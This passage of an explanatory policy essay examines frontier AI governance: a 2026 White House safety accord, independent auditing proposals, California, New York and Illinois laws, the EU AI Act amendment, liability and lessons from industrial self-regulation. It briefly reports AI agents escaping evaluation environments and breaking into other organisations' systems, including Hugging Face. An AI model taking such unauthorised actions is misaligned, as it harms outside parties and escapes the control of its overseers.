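- It will have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth commitment lets auditors report to the board without going through the managers whose product they criticise, which many ethics reviewers cannot do. The third improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which had no system for checking whether companies kept them. Because the six companies made these promises together, none of them has to pay for an audit while the other five avoid it. However, Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them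 before.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it may damage its reputation. But the White House announced no means of enforcement, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A damaged reputation can be a real penalty, as Axon learned when its ethics board resigned, but only if the public hears about the breach. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

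The wording of the third commitment leaves a further gap. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but the company decides what is intended. If our employer sets its monitoring to raise an alert only when the selection ratio falls below 0.5, an auditor could truthfully report that the alert works while the tool keeps selecting women at 0.6 times the rate for men. A strict auditor would also check whether 0.5 was a sensible threshold.

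### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

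The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having the standards but "will aim to have" the committee meet. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could therefore meet in January to review the company's compliance before any audit is finished.

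The order of the dates is also awkward, because the deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. This could help, since an experienced auditor might warn the company that a standard is too vague to test. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later judge its own work, which is the conflict of interest Desai describes.

### What the accord leaves open

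Desai welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists six months with its unreleased models, while the other might pay a friendly consultancy to spend a week reading its policies.

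She proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships, published methods and an independent body to review their work. She also points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and traditional auditors know how to test a company's controls and records, but neither group is qualified to do everything. Her proposals cover who should audit, but they don't include a penalty for a company that fails.

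*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg likewise told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

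Other critics doubt that better auditing rules would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told the Associated Press that "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers were the only way to reduce the harm. The accord itself says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. If Congress did so, it would have to answer the questions the accord leaves open, including what makes an auditor "independent", because a court cannot enforce a duty to hire one without a definition.

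### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues published a much more detailed plan in January 2026, eight months before the accord. In such an audit, outsiders would rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and would also measure how it builds and runs its AI against the standards that apply. Auditors would need secure access to unpublished company information, such as the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

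Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company and not only the products it sells. Recent incidents support this approach. Mascellino recounts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which the company's models reached the internet from evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An audit limited to the finished product would not have covered those environments. The plan includes four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction.

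Audits differ in how much they can prove, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They might, for example, have to trust that the model they tested is the one customers will use. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI.

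At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make such audits possible.

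These levels would make the accord's promise easier to interpret. Readers learn little from a statement that an auditor has approved a company's controls unless they know whether the auditor verified the evidence or took the company's word. The accord doesn't specify a level, so an audit that fell short of even the first would apparently satisfy it.

A verdict can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily. Part of this already exists for smaller systems. Desai describes a new joint service from the American accountants'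 professional body and AIUC, an AI insurance business. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

A government could inspect frontier developers itself, as it inspects restaurants. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments having the technical expertise, staff and speed to keep up with AI. Trump made a cruder version of this argument at the White House, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

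A company can replace a private auditor, unlike a government inspector. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit. One way, suggested by the Gujarat experiment, is for developers to pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

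Their plan also gives government an important role. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, which the government would have to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Governments could also make audits a condition of selling AI to the state, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept them.

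Many of the plan's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and so might gain from a large market in private audits. According to the paper, most of them do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Evidence from New York still supports their argument about capacity. The city found one case of non-compliance in a group of companies where the comptroller's auditors found signs of at least 17. But New York had private auditors too, and few employers published their audits when nobody forced them to. If private auditors examine frontier developers, a public body will still need enough staff to notice when an audit is missing or when an auditor has passed a company it should have failed.

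## What law and liability add, and what they cost

A company can ignore an auditor's report if doing so has no consequences. Governments can create consequences in three main ways. They can require a company to publish its safety practices and report its failures, fine it for breaking a rule, and let the people it harms claim compensation.

Legal duties, fines and liability would each change a different decision at the employer with the hiring tool. If the law makes the employer publish a testing policy and follow it, the head of recruitment can no longer quietly skip this year's test. If skipping the test carries a large fine, the finance director also has a reason to make sure it happens. Liability can affect the employer even without a rule about testing. A woman who proves that the tool unlawfully discriminated against her can recover some of what she lost, so the employer has to consider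 a harm that it could previously leave her to bear.

### From a published promise to a legal duty

Three American states have based laws on the safety frameworks that frontier developers were already writing. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

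The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and reduces these risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

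California also requires the company to comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, they could only search for public evidence and publish scores.

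But the company still decides what to promise. SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be, and a developer whose framework says only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate it. The penalty for breaking a promise may even encourage lawyers to remove firm promises from the next version. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. The law allows such changes as long as the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

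### New York, Illinois and the first compulsory audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a rewritten version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that closely follows California's law. It adds a register of large developers and an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

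All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. They differ mainly as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
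| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audit rules settle some questions the Joint Commitment left open. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Its report must describe any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

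This is much more demanding than an agreement to hire someone "independent". But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next year. In Gujarat, auditors hired on those terms tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. Illinois has no central pool of auditors and does not require anyone to repeat part of an audit. The audit tests whether the company complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

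California, New York and Illinois can influence the whole country because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for a state such as Illinois. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have effectively set a national standard.

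None of the three laws would help the applicants our hiring tool rejects, because the laws cover only harms on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The tool would not meet that threshold even if it rejected every woman in Chicago. Discrimination law would still apply, but the requirements for a framework, an audit and an incident report would not.

### Protection for employees who speak out

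Ali and colleagues interviewed an ethics worker who expected to become a whistleblower one day and saw no protection if he did. California and Illinois now forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee every month what they have done about the report, and share such reports with directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with a director accused in it.

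California makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who is dismissed, for example, has to show that speaking out probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. These rules matter because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

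Both laws protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on advertising and happens to discover a danger must rely on older, more general laws, as must our ethics reviewer, whose employer isn't a frontier developer. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

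### The European Union's AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The European Union regulates both frontier models and ordinary uses of AI, including hiring tools. Its rules for high-risk systems will require risk management, good data, logging and human oversight. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a date in 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

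The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) can help organisations that use high-risk AI test their tools sooner, by letting them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed only the companies that supplied such systems to do this. An employer that never recorded ethnicity for fear of breaking data protection law now has a weaker excuse for not testing.

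The amendment also makes some technical guardrails compulsory. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A provider can break the ban without intending to make such images, if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards could include training the model to refuse or filtering its prompts and output. A company that sells an image generator in Europe can therefore no longer switch off these filters just because customers dislike them.

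The amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, strong powers over certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office's officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to provide access to its systems. They can also appoint outside auditors, who would work for the regulator and not for the company. If a company under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can reject them as inadequate or make them legally binding. The company cannot later revise binding commitments on its own, as it can its safety framework.

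### When a fine changes the decision

Companies sometimes treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could save $5 million by skipping a test that its framework requires. A $1 million fine, or 0.005% of that revenue, would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still come out $4 million ahead.

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For our developer, the maximum would be $600 million. If it expected to be fined that much, even a 1% chance of being caught would cost it $6 million on average, so skipping the test would not pay. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a first offender might reasonably expect a much smaller fine.

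For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also charge a company for each day it refuses to submit to an inspection or obey an order, up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For our developer, that limit is about $2.7 million a day. These daily payments are better suited than a single fine to obtaining documents, because the company owes more the longer it delays.

The American fines may still deter developers more than their size suggests, because a developer can commit several violations at once and a lawsuit by a state may frighten investors and customers. But most of the deterrence has to come from the risk to a developer's reputation. New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

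### Making the company pay for the harm

Liability can cover harms that no legislator thought of. It also directly changes a company's calculation by making it bear more of the damage. The firm in the earlier example bore 30% of a possible harm and needed to bear more than half for its guardrail to pay for itself. If lawsuits made it pay for half of the remaining 70%, its share would rise to 65% and it would install the guardrail.

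Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

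On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over an alleged failure involving agents under test rather than a product on sale. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

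These are allegations, and a court may reject them. But the cases already require OpenAI to answer to a court it doesn't control, which can order it to hand over internal documents. A customer who only complained to the company couldn't force it to do either.

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), explained when a society should prefer liability and when it should prefer regulation. Liability is preferable when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation is preferable when a company could not afford to pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

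AI developers know more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. But a company worth $5 billion has no more to lose from causing $100 billion of damage than from causing $5 billion, since either would bankrupt it. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was to blame. Liability therefore suits harms that are moderate in size and easy to trace, while the risks the state laws address need rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

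Liability can also make companies too careful. If a health chatbot gives 10,000 people useful advice and seriously misleads one, the company may pay heavily for that one and earn very little from the others. It might withdraw the chatbot even though this would leave most users worse off. The state laws also leave enforcement to public officials, and those in Illinois and New York explicitly create no right for private citizens to sue over violations. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, so courts will still face the problem of many hands.

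### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Older industries offer better evidence on whether companies need outside pressure. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Their trade association required members to take part. But in its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring the codes.

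Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic emissions from several thousand chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with other companies, allowing for differences in the plants' size and type of business. They found no evidence that members had improved faster and, if anything, members had improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult without explicit penalties, because companies with poor records can join for the reputation and carry on as before.

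Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with later data in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They estimated that plants whose owners took part in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that participation made accidents less likely. One explanation is that the programme worked where companies had their own reasons to improve. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

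The lesson applies fairly well to AI in one respect. The 2023 White House commitments also had no penalties, and companies appeared to do best on promises that helped advertise their products. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Researchers could measure what the chemical plants released, but nobody can count the disasters an AI safety framework has prevented. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so each one's conduct is easier to notice.

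### When companies police themselves

Some companies do keep their promises, and *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. A plant that used this scheme signalled that it would police itself, and Short and Toffel checked whether its compliance then improved.

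Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

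Defenders of AI self-regulation are right that companies sometimes mean what they promise, and a regulator that answers every admission with a threat may discourage the next one. But in Short and Toffel's study, the promises worked best under heavy inspection, which frontier AI developers do not yet face, and the companies that most needed restraining were the least likely to restrain themselves. Air inspectors also had an established way to decide whether a plant had complied, while AI inspectors will often have to argue about what compliance means. Since the researchers could not assign inspections at random, closely watched plants may have differed from the rest in ways the study did not measure.

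### The case against outside rules

Legislators often act slowly and with poor information, as the EU did with its AI Act. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the EU acknowledges that the technical standards companies needed to comply and the national bodies meant to apply the Act were both late, and that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. It then had to delay the rules shortly before they were due to take effect, so firms that had prepared early got little reward.

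A fixed threshold can also become outdated. All three state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. As training methods become more efficient, a company can build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and these laws will not apply to it. California partly anticipated this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. In Han and colleagues' race model, a blanket safety rule can also discourage fast development that would have been worth the risk.

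Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The company may think the laws are wise, but it may also like rules that mostly require what it already does and carry fines it could easily afford. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch" in their analysis of the bill. None of this proves that OpenAI captured the legislators, who had their own reasons to avoid three conflicting sets of rules.

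Rules can also burden small companies most. The states largely avoid this with the $500 million threshold, although a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information and report critical incidents. Europe has the harder problem because it regulates how AI is used. A startup whose only product ranks job applicants will face the high-risk rules in December 2027, whatever its size. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows that the Act requires penalties to take account of a small company's economic viability, but lower fines don't reduce the cost of testing.

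Finally, companies may comply only on paper. The developers in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study expected little benefit from the documents that regulators wanted, and people tend to write a document badly when they see no point in it. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a law has done more than produce paperwork. Mumtaz and colleagues found 219 AI incidents to which European data protection law, with its large fines, applied. In 92% of them, the public record had too little detail to show whether the organisation had complied.

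### Companies write the rules and the state checks them

Two older proposals would use what companies know without relying on their goodwill. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the first, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes rules suited to its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules from day to day, while government inspectors check that these staff are competent and independent. Breaking the approved rules is against the law. If managers overrule the head of compliance, she must report it to the regulator.

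Under enforced self-regulation, this last duty would make reporting part of our ethics reviewer's job, and the head of recruitment would know this before he overruled her. At present, she has to decide whether to risk her career by going outside the company.

Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to begin with persuasion, then move to a warning, then fines, and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. Most companies would cooperate early because they knew what could follow. This fits Short and Toffel's later finding that companies keep promises best when inspectors are watching but nobody has explicitly threatened them.

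The American state laws adopt only part of this design. Companies write their own frameworks and can be fined for breaking them, but no official has to approve a framework first. The Illinois audits will provide some of the checking from 2028. The AI Office comes closer because it can refuse a company's commitments if they are weak, but only after it has opened an investigation. A state could reasonably approve frameworks for a handful of frontier developers, but there are too many employers with hiring tools for it to read all their rules, so it would have to inspect a sample.

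The second proposal is management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Crum compare to a leash. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and David Lazer explained when to use it. If companies are much alike, a government can require them all to install the same equipment. If it can measure results easily, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. When companies differ and results are hard to measure, it makes more sense for the government to require each company to plan for its own risks, and then to inspect the company's records.

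Catastrophic AI risk clearly belongs in the last group, because nobody can set a performance threshold by counting disasters that have not happened. With hiring tools, however, an inspector can calculate selection rates from an employer's records, so a legislature could set a limit on them if it were willing to settle the dispute over the 0.8 threshold. Management-based rules would leave the employer to settle that dispute instead.

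### A say for the people affected

Some people support outside rules even if companies would choose equally good ones, because they think people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. A rejected job applicant cannot vote for the employer's directors and did not buy its software, but she can vote for the legislators who decide what hiring software may do and try to vote them out if they decide badly. A company's ethics committee might reach the same decision about fairness, but she would have no way to challenge it.

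Elections provide only a weak form of this. People rarely vote on issues such as hiring software, and officials may listen more to companies than to voters. An American developer's model may also affect people in Kenya or Brazil, who cannot vote in American elections. The public can be wrong about technical questions, which is a good reason to let experts choose the test methods but a weaker reason to let them decide which risks other people must accept.

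Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public interest groups a seat in negotiations between companies and regulators, with the same information and the right to sue. Such groups could also make capture harder, since a regulator could not strike a lenient deal in private. Current laws offer much less. In all three states, members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but companies' incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The EU lets people complain to regulators about AI systems and gives equality bodies and similar authorities a right to documents they need for their work. These measures help people object after a decision, but give those affected no part in making it.

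### Systems that outsiders don't know about

Regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to the public. But frontier developers also use powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU Act, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill treat this internal use, and finds gaps in all four.

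An internal model can be more dangerous than the public version. Developers often keep a version that complies with any request, because their researchers find refusals inconvenient. This version may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI writes about 90% of the company's code. A fault in such a model could therefore affect the models the company builds next, while customers and journalists never see the system that caused it.

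California and New York require developers to review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Illinois has since copied the phrase. A company could let ten researchers try a model in January and have 3,000 employees relying on it by June without ever identifying the day extensive use began.

Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and adapts throughout February. By March it might have very different abilities, but the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure, and it could judge each one too small. All three states require large developers to send regulators a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. A summary can be out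 of date when it arrives, however, and it does not include the underlying test results.

Regulators also need information to know which systems to ask about, but can get it only by asking. The proposed federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had something worth demanding. New York's register solves part of this problem by making large developers identify themselves, though they don't have to list the models they use internally. In Europe, companies must provide detailed reports on models they put on the market, but a purely internal model may be covered only by a general description of the company's safety processes. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work inside the plants.

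Some newer powers should help. From 2028 an Illinois auditor will check whether developers follow their own rules on internal use, and the AI Office can inspect premises in Europe. Auditors and inspectors can still miss a model that nobody tells them about. Whistleblowers can reveal a system that managers have concealed, but they have to recognise the danger and accept the risk of speaking out. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that the law can apply to an unreleased system, but in that case the agents had already broken into another company.

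Governments could look for evidence of AI training that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the suppliers keep records. If a law required cloud providers and data centres to report very large runs, a regulator would know when to ask a developer what it had trained. The regulator would learn less about how the developer used the finished model, and nothing about a dangerous model trained below the reporting threshold.
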